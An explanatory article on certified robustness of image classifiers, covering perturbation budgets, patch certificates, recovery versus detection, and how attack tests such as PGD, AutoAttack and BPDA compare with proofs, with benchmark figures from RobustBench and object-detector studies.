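# Certified robustness of image models against attacks with a limited perturbation budget

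## Image classifiers, adversarial changes and guarantees

Certified robustness is the study of mathematical proofs that a model will keep giving the right answer when someone tampers with its input. For image models, the proofs assume a perturbation budget, which limits what an attacker may change in an image. The budget might allow a tiny change to every pixel, or any change to the pixels in a small square. A certificate proves that no attack within the budget can change the model's output on a particular image. Testing a model with attacks cannot prove this, because an untested attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

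### Images and the networks that label them

A computer represents a colour photograph as an array of numbers. A photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for image models, has 50,176 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, making 150,528 numbers in total. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1.

An image classifier is a function that takes such an array and returns a score for every class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the label. ImageNet, the standard large dataset in this field, has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with ten classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the function labels most of the training images correctly. No one writes a rule for what a dog looks like,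 so reading the weights doesn't reveal how a small change to the picture will affect the label.

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks of two kinds. One kind, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image, computing each value from a few neighbouring pixels. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. The part of the image that can affect any one internal value (its receptive field) therefore starts small and grows with depth. ResNet is the most common family of convolutional networks in this literature.

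A vision transformer cuts the image into square blocks and turns each block into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the block's position. Blocks 16 pixels wide give 196 tokens for the dog photograph. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, where every token can draw on every other from the first layer on. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that a transformer can drop the tokens for hidden parts of an image, while a convolutional network has to process the blank pixels. When they hid all but a narrow column of each ImageNet picture, a small transformer was up to 12 percentage points more accurate than a ResNet of similar size. This accuracy matters because several kinds of patch certificate depend on classifying pictures with parts hidden.

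### Adversarial examples and adversarial patches

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed so that a model mislabels it. In the most striking cases, such as the panda picture described in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), people can't tell the changed image from the original.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it a different class of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They succeeded on every sample, for every network they studied. They altered several varied photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion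 over 64 such examples was about 0.0065, or 0.65% of the range of pixel values.

Random noise harms image classifiers far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, and the model still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero. A model can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still misclassify images very close to the original, in directions that random sampling almost never hits.

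Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that these networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear. In a linear function, the score is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Changing one number by 0.01 barely moves the score. But an attacker can change all 150,528 numbers, choosing the direction of each change so that they all move the score the same way, and the small effects add up to a large one.

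All this work assumed an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Patch* and let the attacker completely overwrite a small region of the image with any colours. They optimised a single patch over many training images, at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would work in scenes they had never photographed. In their best-known demonstration, the VGG16 network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table and took another photograph, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. An attacker can download a patch that somebody else designed and use it without knowing the lighting or the other objects in view.

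An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of the image that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with any pixels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, a standard size for results on ImageNet, covers 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels in the dog photograph, or about 2%. It fits in 37,249 positions. If each colour value has 256 possible levels, the number of ways to fill the patch at any one position has more than 7,000 digits, which is far too many to check one by one.

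### What a certificate guarantees

Early defences against adversarial patches cleaned up the image before the classifier saw it, and their designers supported them with attack tests. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) repeated two of those tests. One defence, which smooths out regions where pixel values change abruptly, kept 78% accuracy on ImageNet under a standard attack with a 42 by 42 patch, but only 14% when they redesigned the attack to account for the smoothing. The other defence's accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. They then proposed the first certified defence against patches, arguing that a proof would still hold if attackers found better algorithms.

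To state the guarantee exactly, write *x* for the image, *y* for its right label and *D* for the defended model, meaning the classifier together with whatever defence surrounds it. Write *A*(*x*) for the set of all images that the attacker can make from *x* within the budget. For the dog photograph and the 32 by 32 patch, this set holds every version of the photograph with one such square overwritten, at any position and with any content, as well as the untouched original. The guarantee is then

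$$D(x') = D(x) = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x).$$

In words: whatever allowed change the attacker makes, the label stays what it was, and what it was is correct.

The left equals sign is the certificate, a claim that the model's answer is stable. The right one checks that answer against the known label. If a model labels the dog a wolf and no patch can change that answer, the left equation holds and the right one fails. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which defends against patches by covering parts of the image, requires both equations in its definition of robustness. Since the check needs a known label, the paper certifies labelled test images and does not aim to guarantee the answer on individual images once the model is in use. The certified share of a test set is an estimate of how the model will do in use.

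A missing certificate does not prove that the model is vulnerable on that image. A patch that fools the model may exist, or the proof method may be too weak to rule one out.

### Three measures of accuracy

Researchers summarize a defended model with three percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that are both correctly classified and certified. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular set of attacks.

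Suppose a test set contains 100 labelled photographs, including the one of the dog. Without an attack, the model classifies 90 correctly. The proof method certifies 60 of those 90. A researcher then attacks every image with patches and changes the model's prediction on 17 of the 90.

| Images | Number | Clean accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a certificate | 60 | counts | counts | counts |
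| Right, no certificate, attack failed | 13 | counts | counts | |
| Right, attack succeeded | 17 | counts | | |
| Wrong before any attack | 10 | | | |
| **Total** | **100** | **90%** | **73%** | **60%** |

The exact accuracy under the worst attack the budget allows is unknown, but it must lie between 60% and 73%, because 60 images have a proof and attacks have already fooled 17 of the 90. The 13 images in the second row have no proof, but no attack has fooled them yet. If a stronger attack fooled eight of them, empirical robust accuracy would drop to 65% and certified accuracy would stay at 60%. A better proof method could close the gap by raising certified accuracy.

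Chiang and colleagues tested their certified defence on CIFAR-10 against a 5 by 5 patch, which covers about 2.4% of the picture. Averaged over three models, clean accuracy was 33.9%, empirical robust accuracy 29.1% and certified accuracy 24.9%. The last two figures are upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy, and they are close enough to leave little doubt about how robust these models are. But the models are poor classifiers. Undefended networks in the same comparison classified an average of 66.5% of the clean images correctly, though only 0.4% once attacked. The method also required too much computation for ImageNet.

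A wide gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is harder to interpret. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), a ResNet with a patch defence reached 60.0% certified accuracy on traffic signs and 85.7% accuracy under a digital patch attack. But the experimenters had made that patch to fool the undefended network. An attack designed with full knowledge of the defence (an adaptive attack) might well have lowered accuracy further. Much of the 26-point gap may therefore come from a weak test.

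Clean accuracy has recovered a good deal since 2020. Xiang and colleagues defended a vision transformer against a square patch covering 2% of the image, and reported 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet. The same model scored 84.8% without the defense. The defended model is guaranteed to classify 62.1% of the test images correctly, whatever the attacker puts in the square and wherever the square goes.

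### Recovery and detection

The guarantee discussed so far, that the model returns the right label despite the attack, is called certified recovery. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. It ensures that a harmful attack raises an alarm, but not that the model returns the right label.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) formally defines recovery and detection. Under recovery, every allowed change to the dog photograph leaves the output at "dog". Under detection, any allowed change that moves the output away from "dog", such as a patch that changes it to "cat", must trigger a warning. This definition allows false alarms on harmless pictures. After a warning, the system around the model has to handle the image some other way, such as discarding it or passing it to another procedure.

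In an early example, *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), McCoyd, Park and colleagues slide a grey square, somewhat larger than the patch, across the image and classify the result at each position. Wherever the patch is, a few positions hide it entirely, so the attacker cannot influence those classifications. If one cluster of positions consistently gives "dog" and another consistently gives "cat", the defence treats the image as malicious and does not classify it.

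Whether detecting an attack is enough depends on who can respond to the alarm. Huang, Ma and Li (2021), in *PatchCensor*, argue for detection in driving assistance because they consider it more sensible to warn the driver about an input the system cannot handle than to insist on guessing. That argument doesn't apply to a fully autonomous car, an example given by Xiang and colleagues, because no human can take over. The car still has to decide what to do at the junction, and an alarm doesn't establish whether the sign ahead means stop. An attacker who can trigger the alarm at will can also keep the car from getting any label, which may be all the attacker wanted. Such a car therefore needs a defense that recovers the correct label. Even where a fallback exists, detection methods may call on it frequently, which *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*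 (2025) lists as a weakness.

Recovery is still an active research area. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the same basic definition and try to extend the certificate to images that may already contain a patch when they reach the model.

Detection is easier to prove than recovery, and its certified percentages tend to be higher. Huang and colleagues certified detection on 67.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, with a clean accuracy of 81.8%. Xiang and colleagues compared the two guarantees by running the Minority Reports detection method with their own transformer and masks. Its best certified figure was 74.3%, against 62.1% for recovery. They warn that the numbers are not directly comparable, since an alarm counts as a success for detection but would be a failure for recovery. Reaching 74.3% also lowered clean accuracy. When the detector was tuned to a clean accuracy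 of about 84%, roughly that of the recovery defence, it certified about 60% of the images, no more than the recovery defence.

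## What the attacker is allowed to change

The 2% square in these results is one kind of perturbation budget. Researchers also certify image models against three others, and a certificate for one kind often gives no guarantee against another. A complete threat model must also specify the attacker's knowledge and goals.

### Four kinds of budget

The difference between the original image *x* and a changed image *x′* is *δ* = *x′* − *x*. For the dog photograph, *δ* is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value. Under every budget, the values of *x′* must stay between 0 and 1. Three of the budgets limit a norm of *δ*, a single number that measures its size.

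An L-infinity budget limits the largest change to any one value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

If ε is 0.01, the attacker can change all 150,528 values, but none of them by more than 1% of the range.

An L2 budget limits the total Euclidean size of the change:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le r.$$

The attacker can concentrate this budget or spread it out. With a radius *r* of 1, the attacker can change a single colour value from 0 to 1, or every value in the photograph by about 0.0026.

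An L0 budget limits how many pixels change. Writing *δ*ₚ for the three colour changes at pixel *p*, the condition is

$$\|\delta\|_0 = |\{p : \delta_p \neq 0\}| \le k.$$

*FocusBranch* (2026) defines the budget as a limit on the number of pixels changed, not on how much each one changes. The pixels can be anywhere in the image. Strictly speaking, this count is not a norm, since doubling the change doesn't double the count. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) counts a pixel once even if all three of its colours change. Other researchers count each colour value separately, so a certificate for three changes can mean three whole pixels or just one.

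The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reduced a standard ResNet-50 to about 17% accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images by changing 20 scattered pixels in each. Changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image, reduced accuracy to about 3%.

A patch budget limits the size of the patch. Let *R* be the set of regions it may occupy. Each region *r* is a grid the size of the image, with 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. Let *z* be any image at all. In the notation of Xiang and colleagues, slightly adapted, the set of patched images is

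$$A(x) = \{\, r \odot x + (1-r) \odot z \;:\; r \in R,\; z \in [0,1]^{224 \times 224 \times 3} \,\},$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the photograph outside the patch, and the second fills the patch with the attacker's pixels. For a 32 by 32 patch, *R* has one member for each of the 37,249 positions. The attacker can also leave some pixels in the square as they were, so a certificate against the square covers smaller patches and any shape that fits inside it, such as a disc 32 pixels across.

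### Comparing the budgets

A 32 by 32 patch contains 3,072 colour values. If the attacker moves all of them across their full range, the change has an L2 size of √3,072, or about 55. This maximum requires original values that are all 0 or 1, but moving each value by half the range still gives about 28. Certified L2 radii on photographs are usually of order 1, which is too small to cover even one pixel turning from black to white (about 1.7). An L2 certificate of this size therefore gives no guarantee against a patch.

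The usual way of producing L2 certificates can't close this gap. It takes a vote among a classifier's answers on many copies of the image, each with random noise added. *RRISE* (2026) gives the certified radius as

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹ grows very slowly as *p*_A approaches 1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the factor that can be proved with 99.9% confidence is only about 3.8. A radius of 55 would then require σ to be more than 14, for a picture whose values run from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would leave nothing recognisable of the dog.

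An L-infinity certificate can't usefully cover patch attacks either. A patch can move a pixel value across its whole range, so ε would have to be 1. That budget allows every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label. Conversely, a patch certificate doesn't cover a faint change to the whole photograph, because that change reaches pixels outside any one patch.

Every patch attack is also an L0 attack, with the added constraint that the changed pixels form a block (Levine and Feizi, 2020, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*). A certificate against changes to any 1,024 pixels would therefore cover every 32 by 32 patch, but L0 certificates on photographs have been far smaller. Levine and Feizi's 2019 experiments on 400 ImageNet images reached a median certificate of 16 pixels. Xiang and colleagues' masking defence certifies most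 ImageNet images against changes to about 1,000 pixels, provided that they form a square.

| Budget | Colour values that can change | Limit on each change | Largest L2 size | Ways to choose the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.01 | 150,528 | 0.01 | 3.9 | 1 |
| L2, radius 1 | 150,528 | only the total is limited | 1 | 1 |
| L0, 1,003 pixels | 3,009 | none | 54.9 | more than 10²¹⁰⁰ |
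| Patch, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | none | 55.4 | 37,249 |

### Why a single region is easier to certify against

The last two rows of the table allow almost the same amount of change but differ in how many places the attacker can put it. The patch has 37,249 possible positions, few enough for a computer to check them all. A defender can reduce the work further by using a few dozen masks, each somewhat larger than the patch, placed so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. There are too many combinations of scattered pixels to check, since the number of ways to pick 1,003 of them (2% of the photograph) has more than 2,100 digits.

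The type of budget determines the shape of the set of images a proof has to cover. L-infinity and L2 budgets give convex sets, meaning that any blend of two allowed images is also allowed. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) states that most verifiers that scale well rely on convexity, which L0 sets lack. Patch sets aren't convex either. If one image has a patch in the top left corner and another has one in the bottom right, their average has changes in both corners, which a single patch can't produce.

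Once the patch's position is fixed, the set of patched images is a box, in which the values inside the patch vary freely and the rest stay fixed. The whole patch budget is a union of 37,249 such boxes, and a prover can check them one at a time. An L0 set is also a union of simple pieces, one for each choice of pixels. With only two pixels to change, the dog photograph has about 1.26 billion pieces. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) groups the choices into larger sets of pixels, so that one proof covers many of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen later made that method up to seven times faster on its hardest benchmarks, which use small images such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

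A contiguous attack also affects fewer small views of the image than a scattered one can. Levine and Feizi's 2020 paper illustrates this with an image of 8 by 8 pixels, a 3 by 3 patch and a classifier that sees only four pixels at a time. If the four pixels are chosen at random, the chance that at least one lies in the patch is 0.463. If they form a 2 by 2 block, which may wrap around the edges of the image, the chance is 0.25, because only 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch. If the attacker can instead scatter the nine pixels so that no block contains two of them, they touch 36 of the 64 blocks, which is enough to outvote the untouched blocks.

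Using blocks also makes the proof exact, because on MNIST there are only 784 possible views and the defence can check them all. The best version of the 2019 L0 defence on MNIST shows the classifier 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those pixels, so the defence has to sample from them, and its certificates hold only with high probability.

### What a percentage leaves open

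Researchers usually state a patch budget as a share of the image. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests squares covering 1%, 2% and 3% of ImageNet pictures and 0.4% and 2.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures, the same sizes that Xiang and colleagues used. The 2026 traffic-sign study also assumes one square covering 2.4% of the pixels. But 2% of an image could also be a long strip, two smaller squares or a thousand separate pixels.

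Xiang and colleagues tested their defence on 500 ImageNet images against an attacker who could use any rectangle of at most 1% of the pixels, from a strip one pixel high across the full width to a 22 by 22 square. The defence certified 49.8% of the images, compared with 68.2% when the patch had to be a square. Some of that drop occurs because the defence prepares masks for six larger rectangles, which between them can contain all of the thousands the attacker could choose. One of the six is 12 by 83, or 996 pixels, about twice as many as the attacker may change, so the masks hide more of the picture than the attack itself would require.

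Shape seemed less important in earlier results. Chiang and colleagues found that robustness carried over surprisingly well from one patch shape to another. In *PatchGuard* (2020), certified accuracy depended largely on the number of pixels in the patch and much less on whether it was a square or a longer rectangle. But the PatchGuard defender knows the shape and fits the mask to it, whereas in the test by Xiang and colleagues, one defence has to withstand every rectangle, and the attacker picks the most damaging one. The results are compatible if most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the shape.

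Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of the images against two 1% squares and 63.2% against one 2% square, which has about the same number of pixels. Each of these percentages is based on only 500 images and has a standard error of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Two 22 by 22 squares have about 849 million possible pairs of positions in the dog photograph, and the defence must hide both squares without knowing where either is. *PatchGuard* suggests treating several patches as one large region that contains them all, but this works poorly when they are far apart. As the patches become smaller and more numerous, the problem approaches the L0 problem.

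A percentage also doesn't specify what the patch covers. A 2% square on the dog's back leaves enough of the dog visible to recognise, while a similar square on a distant road sign could hide the whole symbol. Huang and colleagues point out that recovering the right label may then be impossible. The physical size of a sticker that covers 2% of the image also depends on its distance from the camera.

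### What the attacker knows and the defender must decide

Patch certificates usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, including the model's weights and the position of every mask. The attacker has unlimited computing power, can design a new patch for each image, and succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label.

Assuming such a strong attacker doesn't make the proof harder. The guarantee covers every image in *A*(*x*), and the attacker's knowledge only helps them choose among those images. The same guarantee therefore covers weaker attackers. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) note in *PatchDEMUX* that their guarantee holds whether the patch contains an optimised attack or random noise. Huang and colleagues extend the point to accidents, such as a blur on part of the camera lens, provided the blur fits inside the certified region.

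The attacker acts only at test time, so they can't tamper with the model's weights or training data. The patch must also be no larger than the defender assumed. Lyu and colleagues assume that the patch's size is known, but make no assumption about where it is or how the attacker designed it.

The defender has to choose the patch size in advance because the masks must be large enough to hide the patch. If the attacker uses a bigger patch, the certificate no longer applies. Overestimating the size is safe but reduces the number of images that can be certified. Xiang and colleagues certified a transformer on 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the image, 46.1% against a 64 by 64 pixel patch, and 20.5% against a 112 by 112 pixel patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% throughout.

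Defences against norm budgets involve similar choices. Some training methods require the norm and size of the attack in advance. Others calculate the largest budget they can certify for each image, but the defender still has to choose a setting that affects the result. In Levine and Feizi's 2019 defence, that setting is the number of pixels the classifier receives at once. On ImageNet, the median certificate was zero when the classifier received 500 pixels, 16 pixels when it received 1,000 and 11 when it received 2,000.

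## How a certificate differs from an attack test

A defender can study how a model behaves within a chosen budget by attacking the model or by proving something about it. An attack test searches for a changed image that stays within the budget and gets a wrong label. If the search succeeds, the original image is vulnerable, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on the changed image. If the search fails, a different attack may still succeed. A certificate covers every image in *A*(*x*), so the results of a provable defence don't depend on any attack algorithm, as *PatchGuard* points out.

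Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single successful attack within the budget refutes a certificate. Such an attack does not refute a claim of 70% empirical robust accuracy, because that claim already allows the model to fail on 30% of the images.

### Bounds from both sides

Suppose a proof method certifies 62 of 100 test images, all with the right label, and 75 images keep the right label under every attack that a tester runs. If the proofs are correct, the 62 must be among the 75. That leaves 13 undecided images, which no attack has fooled and no proof covers. The model either mislabelled the other 25 from the start or lost them to an attack. A perfect attacker might fool all 13 undecided images or none of them, so

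$$\underbrace{62\%}_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \underbrace{75\%}_{\text{empirical}}.$$

The tester counts an image as a survivor only if it survives every attack. Suppose each of two attacks alone leaves 78 images correctly classified. If the second fools three images that survived the first, 75 survive both.

Attacking the 62 certified images is also worthwhile, because if an attack fooled even one of them, the proof or the software that produced it would have to contain a mistake.

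Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack give lower and upper bounds on a model's true robust accuracy only if they refer to the same model, images and budget. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of result for one defence, but its certificates are for L2 budgets and its attack tests are largely for L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, one version of the model has 54.8% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5. A common L-infinity budget on that dataset lets every colour value change by 8/255, or about 3% of the range. Such a change can have an L2 size of up to 1.74, well outside that radius. A radius of 2 would cover it, but the same model's certified accuracy at that radius is only 12.5%.

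### Soundness and completeness

A certification method is sound if every image it certifies is robust, meaning that no attack within the budget can make the model misclassify it. It is complete if it certifies every robust image. Neither property is very useful alone, because a method that certifies no images is sound and one that certifies every image is complete.

Soundness is essential, since an unsound method doesn't prove anything. Completeness often requires too much computation. As Chiang and colleagues explain, it is hard to compute exactly how much change a given network can tolerate on a given image, so most provers compute a cautious estimate instead, which is often loose.

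An image without a certificate may still be safe. Suppose a prover calculates the range of each class score over all allowed changes to a photograph of a dog. The score for "dog" stays between 4 and 9, and the score for "cat" stays between 1 and 5. Because the ranges overlap, the prover can't rule out that "cat" will score higher, so it issues no certificate. But the change that raises "cat" to 5 may leave "dog" at 7, and the change that lowers "dog" to 4 may leave "cat" at 2. If every other change also leaves "dog" ahead, no attack works. The prover can't establish this because it calculates each score's range separately.

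Software bugs can also invalidate a guarantee that is sound in theory. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods with a testing toolkit, cites the SoundnessBench benchmark, which exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

### How attack tests work

Most attacks on image models follow the gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for each colour value, how fast the model's error would grow if that value increased. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an L-infinity budget, it repeats the update

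$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign} \nabla_\delta L\big(x+\delta^{(t)},\, y\big)\right).$$

Here *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from the right label *y*. At each step, the attacker moves every colour value by α in whichever direction increases the loss. The projection Π then cuts back any change larger than ε, and the attacker also keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. With ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255, a value can reach its limit in four steps, but the best direction for one value depends on all the others, so attackers usually take many more steps. Jung and Szyller take 20. To attack with a patch, the attacker updates only the pixels inside it, lets them take any value, and tries different positions.

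PGD can fail even when the model isn't robust, because the step size may be wrong or the loss may be a poor guide to where the label changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, list badly tuned attacks among the frequent reasons why published defences looked stronger than they were. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that gives an image a different label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the model's outputs.

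The variety of the four attacks matters more than the strength of any one of them. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed dramatically, but at least one always worked well. Even attacks with similar success rates often succeeded on different images, which lowers the combined robust accuracy, as in the example with 75 survivors. According to Talluri's review, when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, they obtained a lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

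A small demonstration in the software library of RobustBench, a project that ranks defended models, shows how a stronger attack can lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. The same model classified 58% of 50 images correctly under ordinary PGD and 54%, or two fewer images, under one of AutoAttack's PGD variants.

AutoAttack's own figures are still upper bounds. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

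### Gradient masking and broken defences

Some defences stop gradient attacks without making the model robust, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of ten levels before classification. The model's score then changes in steps. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. A slightly larger change still moves the pixel to the next level, and adversarial images still exist.

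An adaptive attack can get around a defence that disrupts the gradients an attacker needs. One widely used technique is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence when computing the model's answer but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The approximation can simply treat the defence as returning the image unchanged. Chiang and colleagues used this version to break Digital Watermarking, a patch defence that masks out regions with unusually large gradients. They also tested Local Gradient Smoothing, which had withstood BPDA according to its designers. They broke it by instead taking gradients through the smoothing step itself, even though they allowed patches only in the corners of the ImageNet images.

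The table below gives results for five defences before and after a stronger attack. The last three rows come from the RobustBench leaderboard.

| Defence | Images and budget | Accuracy, first attack | Accuracy, stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | ImageNet, 60 by 60 patch | 71% | 3% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Digital Watermarking | ImageNet, 60 by 60 patch | 45% | 5% | Chiang and colleagues |
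| Digital Watermarking | CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 patch | 59.3% | 15.6% | Chiang and colleagues |
| Stable Neural ODE | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 71.28% | 64.20% | RobustBench |
| k-Winners-Take-All | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 18.50% | 7.40% | RobustBench |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | RobustBench |

The first attack in the last three rows was already AutoAttack. k-Winners-Take-All is a network that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its lower figure came from one more run of a PGD variant and 30 runs of Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

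Even without a new attack, a careful reader could have seen that the CIFAR-10 result for Digital Watermarking was suspect. The defended model classified 45.3% of the clean images correctly but 59.3% of the attacked ones, so leaving the images unchanged would have caused more errors than the attack did. Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes some region of the picture. It tends to remove the patch if there is one, and otherwise removes part of the object. Their own certified model, with 24.9% certified accuracy against the same patch size, had looked much worse than this defence, but it was ahead after the adaptive attack.

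An attack described as adaptive can still be weak. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) reports that a BPDA attack on Local Gradient Smoothing, with patches covering 5% of the image, lowered accuracy by only about seven points. Chiang and colleagues had lowered the same defence's accuracy by 64 points with a patch covering about 2%. The classifiers differed, but a larger patch should help the attacker, so the smaller drop is probably due to a weaker attack. The 2023 paper's own defence lost three points under the same BPDA attack, which the paper presents as evidence of excellent robustness. This evidence is weak, because the attack also had little effect on a defence already known to be broken.

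### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench tries to keep these figures reliable by running AutoAttack on every model and publishing the results. Its maintainers also accept adaptive attacks from outsiders, partly to stop designers from building defences that resist only AutoAttack. For each model they list a "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any accepted attack has produced. They don't require an adaptive attack on every model, because such attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, since they differ for each defence.

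In April 2026, RobustBench's main leaderboard, for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, listed 98 defended models, the newest from 2024. The top model had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack (robust accuracy). An ordinary network of the same general type scored 94.78% and 0%. The best-known early defence, published in 2018, reached 44.04% robust accuracy. Four entries near the bottom had been proposed as robust but scored between 0% and 1.35%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the top model had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

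MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step inside an existing robust network, had the highest AutoAttack score on both datasets, but an adaptive attack using BPDA dropped it to second place on both. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers, still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. It uses the old score of 75.28%, an upper bound on robust accuracy that the adaptive attack has lowered.

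One of the 98 leaderboard entries, a small five-layer network, comes with proofs. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Only about 40 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images have neither a proof of robustness nor a successful attack. But the network classifies just 44.73% of clean images correctly. For the first-place model, attacks show that true robust accuracy is at most 73.71%, and the leaderboard lists no proven lower bound.

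### Patch defences for object detectors

Until recently, patch defences had no comparable common test. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built one for models that find people in pictures and draw boxes around them. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, which they pasted into photographs to produce 94,000 test images. They compared nine empirical defences on patches meant to hide people from the detector, using average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding the people without drawing false boxes. Without a defence, the detectors averaged 30.7 AP on these patches.

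| Defence | How it handles the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | segmentation | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | known patch properties | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | trained patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | segmentation | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | known patch properties | 58.9 | 19.0 |
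| Zmask | known patch properties | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | generative model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The last column is more useful for security because an attacker can choose the patch. Zmask helps considerably on average, but one detector using it still scores close to zero against its worst patch. The results also depend on which patches are tested. SAC scored 51.8 against one attack and 4.2 against another, a cloak pattern of a kind absent from its training data. After the experimenters retrained SAC on their own collection, which didn't include the cloak, it scored 71.3 against the cloak.

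The experimenters had designed these patches against the undefended detectors. Most of the defences were much weaker against attacks designed for the defences themselves, and the experimenters describe SAC as easily bypassed. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which introduced SAC, had reported little loss under the strongest adaptive attack its team could find. Each team may have accurately reported what it tried, but the later result shows that the earlier attack wasn't strong enough.

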